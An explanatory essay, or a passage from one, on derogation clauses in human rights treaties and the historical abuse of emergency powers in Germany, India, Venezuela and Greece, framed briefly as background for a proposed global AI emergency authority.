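# Abuse of emergency powers, the derogation safeguards in international law, and their use for a global AI emergency authority

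## What derogation is and which treaties allow it

A state of emergency is a legal condition, declared by a government or parliament, that gives the executive powers it lacks in normal times. These powers often include wider arrest and detention, military courts, and bans on movement, meetings or publication. Some countries call it a state of siege, a state of exception or martial law. Governments have declared states of emergency during wars, after attempted coups and terrorist attacks, and in response to the coronavirus in 2020.

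A state facing war or disaster may need some of these powers. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE, 2018) counts protecting society at such times among the state's responsibilities. But many of the powers would be unlawful in peacetime, and whoever holds them gains from keeping them. A president who can detain critics and ban demonstrations is harder to vote out, and is often the first to decide whether the danger has passed.

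The states that wrote human rights treaties after the Second World War allowed a government to suspend some of its promises in an emergency, which is called derogation, and set conditions to stop it from suspending too much or for too long. The two main provisions are Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966; the ICCPR or the Covenant) and Article 15 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950; the European Convention on Human Rights, or ECHR). A global AI emergency authority is a proposed international body that could declare an emergency over artificial intelligence and order, for example, a halt to training new systems. It would raise the same problem on a larger scale, so the treaty conditions are an obvious place to look for safeguards.

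### Derogation and limitation

A state derogates from a human rights treaty when it temporarily suspends some of its obligations under the treaty, on conditions the treaty sets. A limitation restricts a right for aims such as public health or public order, and the treaty allows it at any time, without derogation. A state can impose a curfew under a derogation or as a limitation.

To slow an epidemic, a government might order everyone to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. for three weeks. Article 12 of the Covenant guarantees freedom of movement, but its third paragraph permits restrictions that have a basis in law, are necessary for public health, public order, national security, morals or the rights of others, and are consistent with the other Covenant rights. A curfew that meets those tests is a limitation, so the right stays in force. The government does not have to notify anyone abroad,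 and anyone fined for breaking the curfew can argue that it was unnecessary.

Now suppose the government proclaims a state of emergency, informs the other parties to the Covenant that it is suspending Article 12, and issues the same order. The curfew then rests on a derogation. The government may go further than Article 12 normally allows, but it has to show that the emergency threatens the life of the nation and that the curfew goes no further than the situation strictly requires. When the emergency ends, the government must announce this and restore the right.

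Real curfews can be far harsher than this one. In Serbia in 2020, according to the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights (BCHR), the weekend curfew ran from 5 p.m. on Friday to 5 a.m. on Monday. People over 65 spent as many as 34 days under full lockdown, with one early-morning slot a week for buying food. A curfew that is severe enough counts as a deprivation of liberty rather than a restriction on movement, and a separate, stricter article governs it. Human Rights in Context's *Home Curfew in the Context of COVID-19* describes how lawyers in Belgium and the Netherlands argued over where that threshold lies.

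A government that derogates does not admit to breaking the treaty. States usually write that their measures "may" involve a derogation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that the Court first asks whether the measure is compatible with the right under the ordinary rules, and examines the derogation only if it is not. The Court can therefore decide a case without ruling on the derogation. Romania notified a derogation on 17 March 2020, the day after its president declared an emergency, and sent updates until the emergency ended on 14 May. A Romanian member of the European Parliament then challenged the lockdown under the right to liberty rather than freedom of movement. The Court found that the lockdown had not deprived him of his liberty and left the validity of the derogation undecided.

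Conversely, measures taken under a domestic state of emergency can comply with a right as it ordinarily applies. French authorities used emergency legislation to impose a home curfew on a man and forbid him to leave the municipality of Champagne-sur-Oise. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *The home curfew imposed on the applicant* (2023), the judges held unanimously that these measures did not infringe his freedom of movement.

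The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor compliance with the Covenant, prefers that states use ordinary limitations on rights rather than derogate from them. In its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), it took the view that ordinary restrictions on movement or assembly are generally enough in a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident, so derogating from those rights would not be justified. It repeated this advice in its *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

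The drawback of that advice is that a limitation needs no proclamation or notice to other states, so a government can confine people for weeks without the publicity that a derogation brings. Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the European Court's case law, also objected that if judges class lockdowns as restrictions on movement, outside the right to liberty, governments can reuse the principle in crises whose existence is easier to dispute, such as terrorism. The United Kingdom and Turkey have not ratified the protocol on freedom of movement, so neither that protocol nor the right to liberty would protect people there from such a lockdown.

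Turkey had already shown the risk of imposing curfews without declaring an emergency. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined such curfews in its *Opinion on the Legal Framework governing Curfews* (2016). It wanted Turkish law to spell out the procedure, time limits and parliamentary and judicial supervision for any curfew, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Venice Commission calls curfews in Turkey 'unconstitutional'*.

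The objection is right about publicity, but derogation is not the safer route overall, because it lets a government restrict a right further than the treaty ordinarily allows. Some governments also took neither route properly. The International Law Association (ILA, 2020) counted 36 derogations notified by 5 May 2020, while the Human Rights Committee had learned of several other states that had taken emergency measures seriously affecting Covenant rights without notifying any derogation.

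Even a valid derogation does not suspend a right entirely. *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency*, a chapter of a manual for judges and lawyers, describes limitations and derogations as a continuum, with the core of the right surviving throughout. The Human Rights Committee calls the two clearly distinct but requires both to be proportionate. It also requires a government to justify each measure it takes under a derogation, as well as the decision to derogate.

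### Article 4 and Article 15

The drafters disagreed about whether to have a derogation clause. *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency* traces the argument through the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, where the United Kingdom first proposed a clause in June 1947. Britain argued that without one, a state at war might set the whole treaty aside. The United States preferred a single general limitation clause. Lebanon objected that the term "public emergency" was too vague. Chile had earlier accepted the draft but opposed it in 1950, arguing that such indefinite wording would permit every kind of abuse and that the ordinary exceptions for national security and public order already covered war and calamity.

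France at first opposed the derogation clause but became its most useful supporter. It argued that only a derogation article could list the rights that could not be suspended in any emergency, and that such a list was needed against dictatorial regimes. Uruguay saw another benefit in the clause, which was that states would have to answer to each other for suspending rights. The critics lost the vote, but their fear of abuse led to most of the conditions in the final text, since the first British draft had hardly any.

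The European drafters worked from an early version of the same article, according to the Cour européenne des droits de l'homme's *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme* (2025). They finished in November 1950, while the United Nations commission kept amending its text until 1952. The two articles therefore have the same basic structure but differ in detail.

| Condition | ICCPR, Article 4 | ECHR, Article 15 |
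|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation |
| Proclamation | The state must officially proclaim the emergency | No express requirement |
| Strict necessity | Measures only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation" | Same words |
| Other international law | Measures must be consistent with the state's other obligations | Same rule |
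| Non-discrimination | No discrimination solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | Nothing in Article 15; a general ban in Article 14 |
| Non-derogable rights | Provisions of seven articles, including life, torture, slavery and freedom of religion | Provisions of four articles, including life (except deaths from lawful acts of war), torture and slavery |
| Notification | Immediate notice to the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, of the provisions suspended and the reasons; a further notice on the date the derogation ends | The state keeps the Council of Europe's Secretary General fully informed of measures and reasons, and reports when they cease |

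The word "war" makes little practical difference. The European Court has never had to define it, because serious violence short of war is likely to count as a public emergency anyway.

The requirement to proclaim an emergency officially matters more. France proposed it in 1950 to stop states from derogating arbitrarily, and in 1952 had it restored after a British amendment had left it out. It can still bind European states that are party to the Covenant, because the European Convention requires derogations to be consistent with a state's other international obligations. Two applicants made this argument in *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993). They lost on this point because the European Court of Human Rights found that the Home Secretary's statement to the House of Commons was in keeping with an official proclamation.

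Article 4 of the Covenant omits "political or other opinion" from its forbidden grounds of discrimination, although Article 2, the general non-discrimination clause, includes it. Read literally, Article 4's non-discrimination condition would not prohibit an emergency measure that singled out the opposition, though strict necessity might. The Human Rights Committee narrows this gap by holding that some elements of the right to non-discrimination survive every emergency. Article 14 of the European Convention does include political opinion, and the Court considers unjustifiable discrimination when it decides whether a measure was strictly required. Article 18 of the European Convention, which has no equivalent in the Covenant, also forbids states to apply a permitted restriction for any purpose other than its prescribed one.

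### The American Convention and the African Charter

Article 27 of the American Convention on Human Rights, adopted in San José in 1969, follows the same pattern with a different threshold. It permits derogation in war, public danger or another emergency that threatens "the independence or security of a State Party". A government can arguably equate this with a threat to its own survival more easily than it could under the Covenant's wording, which Chile had praised in 1952 because it concerned the life of the nation, not that of the government or the state. Article 27 is stricter about time, however, because it expressly limits measures to the period the situation requires. The conference rejected Mexico's proposal to drop the conditions on other international obligations, discrimination and non-derogable rights.

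The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause. The African Commission, which supervises the Charter, concludes that states may not derogate from it, and held in a case against Chad that even civil war did not excuse violations. If the Commission is right, the Charter also limits African states' derogations under Article 4 of the Covenant, because those derogations must not breach a state's other treaty obligations.

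### Who supervises, and with what force

The parties to the Covenant elect the Human Rights Committee's eighteen members, who serve four-year terms in a personal capacity. The Committee examines states' reports, issues decisions called "views" on individual complaints, and writes general comments setting out how it interprets the treaty. It can hear a complaint only against a state that has separately accepted the Covenant's Optional Protocol. In its *General Comment No 33* (2008), the Committee conceded that it is not, as such, a judicial body when it considers complaints, but described its views as an "authoritative determination". It also recorded that some states had refused to accept its views.

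García Escobar (2023) explains in *The normative value of Human Rights treaty bodies' interpretations* that neither views nor general comments are binding. Other courts may still rely on them. In *Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice gave "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation but said it had no duty to follow it. In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*, the court departed completely from the interpretation of another treaty body, the committee on racial discrimination. García Escobar links the court's caution to the uneven quality of these bodies' legal reasoning.

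General Comment 29, which replaced a guide from 1981, has the same intermediate standing. The treaty itself binds the state where the comment restates Article 4. Where the Committee goes beyond the article's list of protected rights, for instance by holding that states must respect the fundamental requirements of a fair trial even in an emergency, a government can dispute the reading and has the right to submit observations under Article 40 of the Covenant. The government would be disagreeing with the body that the treaty charges with monitoring it, but it would not face a court order.

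A state that loses a case at the European Court of Human Rights must obey the judgment. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation claiming to be a victim may apply after trying domestic remedies, and one state may bring a case against another. The Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the member governments, supervises compliance and can, by a two-thirds vote, refer a state that refuses to comply back to the Court. The weakness is in the Court's review, because the judges give national authorities wide latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in judging both the emergency and the response to it.

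### The steps of a lawful derogation

For a state that is party to both treaties, the conditions amount to a procedure:

1. **Decide whether the emergency is grave enough.** The government must be able to show a threat to the life of the nation, and that ordinary limitations would not be adequate.
2. **Declare it and notify.** The competent authority proclaims the emergency under national law. The government then informs the other parties which provisions it is suspending and why, and sends a further notice if it extends the emergency or adds measures.
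3. **Choose the rights and fit the measures.** Non-derogable rights stay untouched. Every other measure must be strictly necessary in duration, territory and scope, free of forbidden discrimination and consistent with the state's other obligations.
4. **Submit to review.** People must keep an effective remedy while the emergency lasts, and the government has to keep asking whether it still needs the powers.
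5. **End it.** The government lifts the measures, restores the suspended rights in full and notifies the other parties that the derogation is over.

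## How emergency powers have been used to keep rulers in office

Entrenchment is the use of temporary powers to make a ruler or ruling group harder to remove. German chancellors governed by decree instead of through parliament, India's prime minister jailed the opposition and rewrote the constitution, and Venezuela's president persuaded a friendly legislature to hand over its powers. The derogation procedure constrained none of them. German democracy fell before the treaties existed, India joined the Covenant only in 1979, and Venezuela's enabling law of 2000 suspended no rights, so the government had nothing to notify.

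### Germany, 1930 to 1933

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution let the president act alone when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and freedom of assembly. The main check was the Reichstag, the elected house of parliament. The president had to inform it at once of any measures he took and withdraw any it rejected. A later law was supposed to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

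The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than 130 times, partly against armed uprisings, and the republic survived. The parliamentary check failed in July 1930. When the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plan, President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag under another article of the constitution and issued a new version of the decree while there was no sitting parliament to object. The Nazi party rose from 12 seats to 107 in the election that September, and decrees gradually replaced legislation. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued around sixty emergency decrees. One of them removed the government of Prussia, the largest German state, and put its police under national control.

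Adolf Hitler therefore inherited a government that already ran on decrees when Hindenburg made him chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Reichstag building burned on 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended all seven rights "until further notice". Its stated purpose was defence against Communist violence. Police could now hold people indefinitely without taking them before a judge, and the national government could take over the powers of the states.

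Germany held an election in early March 1933. *When Democracy Breaks* (Fung, Moss and Westad, 2024) describes it as the last election open to opposition parties, held amid Nazi terror. The Nazis still won less than half the vote. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The Reichstag Fire Decree stayed in force until 1945.

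Article 48 was only partly to blame. Fung and colleagues point out that groups hostile to democracy had kept much of their power after the revolution of 1918 and 1919. But the decrees of 1930 to 1932 had accustomed officials, judges and voters to government without parliament, and each decree was at least arguably legal.

### India, 1975 to 1977

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad ruled that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken electoral law. It annulled her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. She appealed. Just before midnight on 25 June, the president declared an emergency on her recommendation, claiming a threat to internal security, as Prakash recounts in *Emergency Chronicles*.

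The police arrested opposition leaders on the night India's Emergency began in 1975. Over the following months, the authorities imprisoned more than 100,000 political opponents, independent journalists and dissenters, according to *The Indian Emergency (1975–1977) in Historical Perspective* (Bose and Jalal, 2025). The government suspended fundamental rights and barred the courts from hearing habeas corpus petitions, in which prisoners challenge the legality of their detention. The Supreme Court upheld that bar by four votes to one in April 1976. Newspapers had to submit their reports to censors. A general election was due by March 1976, but Parliament postponed it twice while many opposition members were in jail.

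Gandhi's majority also changed the constitution. The Thirty-eighth Amendment, of August 1975, barred courts from reviewing the declaration of an emergency. The Thirty-ninth, passed days later, took disputes over the prime minister's election out of the courts' hands while her own appeal was pending. The Forty-second, in 1976, lengthened parliament's term from five years to six.

With the press and the courts silenced, the government could carry out policies unrelated to internal security. Jaffrelot and Anil, in *India's First Dictatorship*, hold the prime minister's son Sanjay, who had no government office, largely responsible for mass sterilisation programmes and the deportation of slum-dwellers from the cities. They also found that southern India largely escaped, which they credit to the country's federal system.

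In January 1977 Gandhi called an election, apparently expecting to win, and in March she lost. Bose and Jalal count 19 months of authoritarian rule and Jaffrelot and Anil count 21, presumably because the first count ends when the election was called and the second when the emergency formally ended.

The new parliament reversed most of the changes. The Forty-fourth Amendment (1978) let courts review emergency declarations again and restored the five-year term. It also replaced "internal disturbance", the ground Gandhi had used, with "armed rebellion". An emergency in India can no longer suspend the right to life and personal liberty, and a declaration lapses after a month unless both houses approve it by a special majority.

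Prakash argues that the Emergency came as much from Indian democracy's troubled relationship with popular politics as from Gandhi's wish to keep power, and Bose and Jalal trace its legal roots to colonial rule. These historians' accounts matter to anyone designing safeguards because the powers Gandhi used were already in the constitution.

### Venezuela, 1999 to 2016

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in February 1999 and called a referendum by decree on replacing the constitution, though the existing constitution did not authorise him to. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries likens the decree to emergency rule. Chávez designed the new constituent assembly so that his supporters would dominate it. He and the assembly then declared a "legislative emergency", which in practice sidelined the elected congress.

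Through an enabling law, a legislature lets the president make laws by decree for a fixed time. Venezuelan presidents before Chávez had used such laws, but the old constitution confined them to economic and financial matters. The 1999 constitution dropped that restriction and required a three-fifths vote. In November 2000 the National Assembly gave Chávez these powers for a year, on the grounds of an urgent need for "legal and civil security". He issued 49 decrees, most of them just before the year ran out, including major laws on land and oil.

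This case is weaker evidence of entrenchment than the other two. Nobody was jailed under the decrees, and Venezuela went on holding competitive elections for several years. Chávez also took control of the courts, the prosecution service and the electoral authority by other means. The enabling law mattered because it made the transfer of legislative power routine. In December 2010, citing floods, an outgoing assembly granted Chávez another 18 months of decree powers. Weeks later, newly elected members took their seats and his party lost its three-fifths majority.

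Venezuela's formal emergencies came later, under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. He declared an economic emergency in January 2016, the month after the opposition won the parliamentary election. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, his government used emergency powers to harass and sideline members of parliament.

### Warning signs

An outside observer could have seen each of the following at the time, without knowing what the leader intended:

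- **The declaration follows a threat to the leader's own position.** Gandhi's came 13 days after the court ruling against her, and Maduro's weeks after he lost the assembly.
- **The executive gets around a legislature that objects.** Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag for revoking a decree.
- **The measures have no end date.** The Reichstag Fire Decree applied "until further notice".
- **The government detains opponents or journalists without trial, especially before a vote.**
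- **The government postpones elections or lengthens its own term.**
- **The government takes the emergency, or the leader's own case, away from the courts.**
- **Decrees cover subjects unrelated to the stated danger.** Sterilisation had no connection with India's internal security.

The last three are the clearest signs of abuse, because a government can rarely explain them by the emergency. Detentions are harder to interpret, since a real insurrection also leads to arrests.

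### Emergency rule under other names

In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, the full report of the Israel Democracy Institute's study, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Each had been a clear democracy for at least 15 consecutive years and had then undergone autocratization, the gradual dismantling of democracy from within by its leaders. Dagan and Benvenisty looked for formal declarations of emergency and also for measures like Venezuela's enabling law, which would not appear in a register of declared emergencies.

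They identified three channels by which emergencies damaged democracy in these countries. The first is the use of formal emergency powers, as in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016. In India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government has used them mainly against opposition-governed states. One such power, President's rule, lets the national government replace a state government it considers unfit. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report that governments have frequently misused this power.

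Governments can also use equivalent powers that the law does not class as emergency powers. Examples include the 49 Venezuelan decrees and the many presidential orders issued at the request of Modi's government. The Israel Democracy Institute considers those orders, taken together, to be undeclared rule by decree. The practice is also common outside the five countries. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many governments used executive decrees as a substitute for a state of emergency during the first wave of the coronavirus pandemic.

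The third channel is rhetoric, in which a leader describes opponents as enemies and a measure as too urgent for normal debate. If the legislature believes these claims, the leader may not need any special power. South Korean presidents had used such language for years before one of them declared martial law in December 2024.

Treaty supervision deals mostly with the first channel. A government that uses the second or third does not have to notify anyone abroad, and neither does one that relies on ordinary limitations on rights.

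The study cannot show how often emergencies lead to autocratization, because it includes only countries where democracy had declined. It acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact and that a regime can change without an emergency. Estimating the risk requires a sample that also includes countries where democracy did not decline.

### What the cross-national studies found

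In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. They had explained the design of an earlier version in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They measured democracy using ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which collects them from more than 3,000 country experts. From these ratings, they identified 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They then matched the cases with two sources of data on declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

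The 75 per cent increase is relative. If a democracy would otherwise have a 4 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, the increase would raise that chance to 7 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The first version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), reported an increase of 59 per cent for the same period and the same number of countries. The size of the increase evidently depends on choices in the analysis, though both versions found one.

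In the earlier version, 86 per cent of the democracies that declined during an emergency went on to collapse. We can infer little about emergencies from this figure without the corresponding rate for democracies that declined in normal times.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful, about 13 per cent. It counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its constitutional powers during it, or continued it past the constitutional time limit. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and political turmoil led to more unlawful emergencies than natural disasters did.

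Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, which appears to count against this popular safeguard. In a narrower analysis of 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more breaches of the constitution in countries with two chambers, in those hit by recession, and in those whose constitutions listed more grounds for an emergency.

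The second-chamber result does not mean that requiring such approval makes governments behave worse, because each additional requirement is one more rule to break. A president who ignores the upper house acts unlawfully only where the constitution requires its consent, although the conduct is the same elsewhere. A government that expects to lose the vote in the second chamber also has a reason to skip it. The result does show that a required vote will not restrain a government willing to act without it.

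The pandemic reversed one of these patterns. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies in 2020 and 2021, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. The way unlawfulness is measured may again explain this, since a constitution that sets real limits gives a hurried government more ways to breach them. In any case, whether an emergency is lawful is a poor measure of whether it keeps a ruler in power. Hindenburg had constitutional authority to issue the Reichstag Fire Decree, while a cabinet that misses a deadline for parliamentary approval during an epidemic may not be trying to entrench itself.

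### Whether emergencies cause the decline

Leaders who already intend to keep themselves in power have more reason to declare an emergency. If they would have weakened democracy anyway, a study will find a correlation between emergencies and democratic decline even if the emergency powers had no effect. Some leaders may also help cause the crisis. According to *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, the existence of emergency powers gives leaders an incentive to invite crises that let them claim those powers.

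Major government crises, riots and revolutions can weaken a democracy without any declaration of emergency, and Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *States of Emergency after Domestic Turmoil*, found that these were the events most likely to trigger one. Political violence and intense polarisation preceded all eleven of the breakdowns that Fung and colleagues collected. Controlling for income and inequality does not remove these influences. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this problem in the first version of their paper, where they compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy as well as something that speeds its decline.

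Natural disasters partly avoid the problem, because a government cannot cause an earthquake to get emergency powers, though it can still exploit one. After a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in 1930, the new president, Rafael Trujillo, imposed martial law and emergency taxes and seized bank accounts. Bjørnskov and Voigt consider these measures instrumental in establishing his dictatorship, which lasted decades.

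Bjørnskov and Voigt compared disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for how many people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, particularly the power to suspend rights. In severe disasters, governments with such powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They concluded that many governments used the powers for purposes other than rescue.

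That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If misuse of emergency powers caused the extra deaths, the effect should be concentrated where governments had invoked them, but the results were similar whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Countries whose constitutions give the executive wide powers may instead have more deaths for other reasons, such as the quality of their building inspections or rescue services. However, the estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, so the data do not rule out misuse.

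In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared types of emergency in established democracies from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, while those declared after natural disasters were not. This suggests that emergency powers do not corrupt every government that holds them. They seem more dangerous during political conflict, when the people whose rights the government suspends are often its rivals. Disaster emergencies may also be shorter and narrower, which could explain some of the difference.

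Many governments declare emergencies for ordinary reasons. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) reports that countries were more likely to declare an emergency during the pandemic when many of their neighbours had done so. Declarations were not significantly associated with the number of deaths, since many governments acted before the disease had spread. But states with weak democratic institutions, between autocracy and full democracy, were the most likely to declare one. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found fewer declarations in election years, perhaps because leaders expect voters to dislike such declarations. It also found that repression increased substantially after a government declared an emergency over terrorism.

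The statistics therefore support treating an emergency as a warning, especially in a divided country with weak institutions, but they do not establish how much of the later decline would have happened without it. The case histories are better evidence on that point because they show what particular powers made possible. Gandhi, for example, could not have kept so many opponents in jail without the power to detain people and bar habeas corpus.

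### Democracies that gave the powers back

Wartime Britain showed two of the warning signs. From 1939 the government could detain people without trial, and Parliament postponed the general election due in 1940. But Parliament passed a new act each year to extend the delay, and the parties governed in coalition. Britain voted in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended, and Winston Churchill lost office.

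Canada's government declared an emergency on 14 February 2022 over protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, and revoked it nine days later. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the declaration was unlawful because the government had lacked sufficient grounds, but the emergency did nothing to keep the government in office. Emergency powers were returned once even in Weimar Germany, where Ebert handed executive power to the head of the army in November 1923, after Hitler's first coup attempt, and the general gave it back early the next year.

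These countries are not rare. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) followed 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries very quickly returned to their earlier level of civil liberties. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency, and some countries may never have recovered.

Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. Fung and colleagues, however, argue that written rules protect little unless politicians and citizens are committed to democracy. India gives some support to both views. Its highest court ruled against the detainees in 1976, and its parliament approved nearly everything the government asked for. But Gandhi held an election, accepted defeat, and left office.

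## Deciding whether there is an emergency

The Covenant and the European Convention both require a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but neither defines the phrase. Most of the case law on its meaning comes from Strasbourg, where governments have usually persuaded the judges of the European Court of Human Rights that an emergency existed. Two claims failed there, one by Greece after army officers seized power in 1967 and one by Armenia after its 2008 presidential election.

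### What threatens the life of a nation

The standard definition comes from *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). In July 1957 the Irish government brought into force a power to detain people without trial, aimed at the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a banned armed group that was raiding Northern Ireland from Irish territory. The government held Gerard Lawless, whom it suspected of IRA activity, for five months, along with some 120 others. The Court found that such detention breaks the Convention in normal times, so Ireland could win only if it had validly derogated. It took the treaty's phrase to mean "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency" that affects the whole population and endangers "the organised life of the community of which the State is composed".

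The Court found that Ireland met that test because a secret army was using violence within the country, its operations abroad were jeopardising relations with Britain, and attacks had increased alarmingly since the autumn of 1956. Yet the judges acknowledged that Irish public institutions were still working more or less normally. A state evidently does not have to be close to collapse, so the test is easier to meet than the words "life of the nation" suggest.

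The definition now has four parts, which come from *The Greek Case*, an October 1969 report by the European Commission of Human Rights. The Commission, since abolished, examined complaints before they could reach the Court.

The emergency must be actual or imminent. Only the French text of the *Lawless* judgment mentions imminence, but the Commission followed that text because it is the authentic version. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state need not wait for disaster to strike before it acts. According to the Court's guide to Article 15, judges look mainly at what was known when the government derogated, though they may consider facts that emerged later. The Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, and the one in Northern Ireland lasted many years.

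The emergency must also affect the whole nation, though the violence can be confined to one region. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted terrorism in Northern Ireland and in south-east Turkey as national emergencies. In the Northern Ireland case, it cited the danger to the United Kingdom's territorial integrity as well as to the province's institutions and inhabitants. But a government that derogates for one region cannot rely on the derogation elsewhere. In *Case of Barseghyan v. Armenia* (2021), the Court held that Armenia's derogation, which covered only the capital, Yerevan, could not justify banning a rally in another city or arresting someone there for urging people to join.

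Next, the crisis must threaten the continued organised life of the community. This is the vaguest part of the test. In the Greek case, the Commission made it more concrete by asking whether vital supplies, utilities and services were still running and whether the police could keep order.

Finally, normal measures, including the restrictions the Convention allows for public safety, health and order, must be plainly inadequate. In *Lawless* the judges accepted that the criminal courts could not deal with the IRA, because it was secretive, people feared it, and it carried out most of its attacks across the border, where Irish police could not gather evidence. They also concluded that sealing the border instead would have harmed the population more than the emergency required.

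### The margin of appreciation

The Court leaves national authorities a wide margin of appreciation on whether an emergency exists and what is needed to overcome it, reasoning that they are in direct and continuous contact with "the pressing needs of the moment". Judges reading the file years later in another country cannot easily tell how close a coup or a bombing campaign came to succeeding. The margin is limited, because the Court still reviews the authorities' decisions and considers which rights the government suspended, for how long and in what circumstances.

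In practice, the judges of the European Court of Human Rights ask whether the government could reasonably have believed there was an emergency. They have accepted that there was one in Northern Ireland, in south-east Turkey, in Britain when it feared attacks after 11 September 2001, and in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016. Deference only partly explains why the judges accept governments' claims so often. According to the Court's guide, nobody disputed that there was an emergency in the cases about Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey.

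The argument from closeness is weakened because the officials nearest to events also gain power from the declaration, so some critics think the Court defers too much. But other people in the country are also close to events, including judges, ombudsmen and former ministers. In both of the claims that failed, what these people had said, or the fact that they never had the chance to speak, counted against the government.

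### Greece, 1967

Army officers took power in Athens on 21 April 1967, five weeks before a parliamentary election. They cancelled the election, banned political parties and suspended ten articles of the constitution. In May they told the Council of Europe that internal dangers threatened public order and the security of the state. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece in September.

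Greece's new government replied that the Commission had no authority over the acts of a revolution. It added that it was entitled to a margin of appreciation in any case, as the Commission recorded in its *Decision of the Commission as to the Admissibility of Certain New Allegations* (1968). The Commission took the case anyway. It allowed the government some latitude but required it to prove the emergency.

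The government claimed that Communists were about to take over, that constitutional government was in crisis and that public order was breaking down. The European Commission of Human Rights' investigators, who heard some of the witnesses in Athens, found little sign of a takeover. The arms caches were negligible in size and quality. A "General Plan of Action" directed against the political right mentioned using force only if the conservative party postponed the election indefinitely, or lost it and refused to hand over power. The investigators also pointed out that the government had produced only slender evidence despite having access to every secret file in the country.

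Public order was tense, but the police were in control. Two of the five Athens demonstrations that April had turned violent, and in the worse one 51 police officers and 17 demonstrators were hurt. The police had never needed the army's help, and they had cleared occupied university buildings in Salonica within minutes. The organisers of a banned march had called it off. Of 23 strikes since the start of the year, only two had lasted longer than two days.

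The prime minister whom the officers had overthrown testified that there had been no emergency, as did his ministers of public order and defence. They had an obvious grievance against the new rulers, but the figures on strikes and demonstrations in the new government's own submissions supported their testimony.

The government also predicted that the May election would bring in a coalition dominated by Communists, that disorder would outgrow the police, and that conscript soldiers would refuse to fire on the crowds. The investigators did not think such a coalition was even likely. The officers had rounded up many Communists very quickly on 21 April, which suggested to the investigators that the Communists could not have organised anything in a crisis. Two of the investigators reserved their opinion, but in November 1969 the full Commission concluded that there had been no emergency.

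Greece also argued that the danger continued after the coup. A security official listed 36 illegal organisations and 29 bomb explosions in Athens, one of which had killed a woman. But in a speech in March 1969, the prime minister, Georgios Papadopoulos, had said that the country faced no danger from any side. Officials said the danger was small because the emergency measures were in force. No evidence could refute that argument, because officials could credit the measures for any calm and cite any violence as a reason to keep them. The Commission found the measures unjustified for the later period too.

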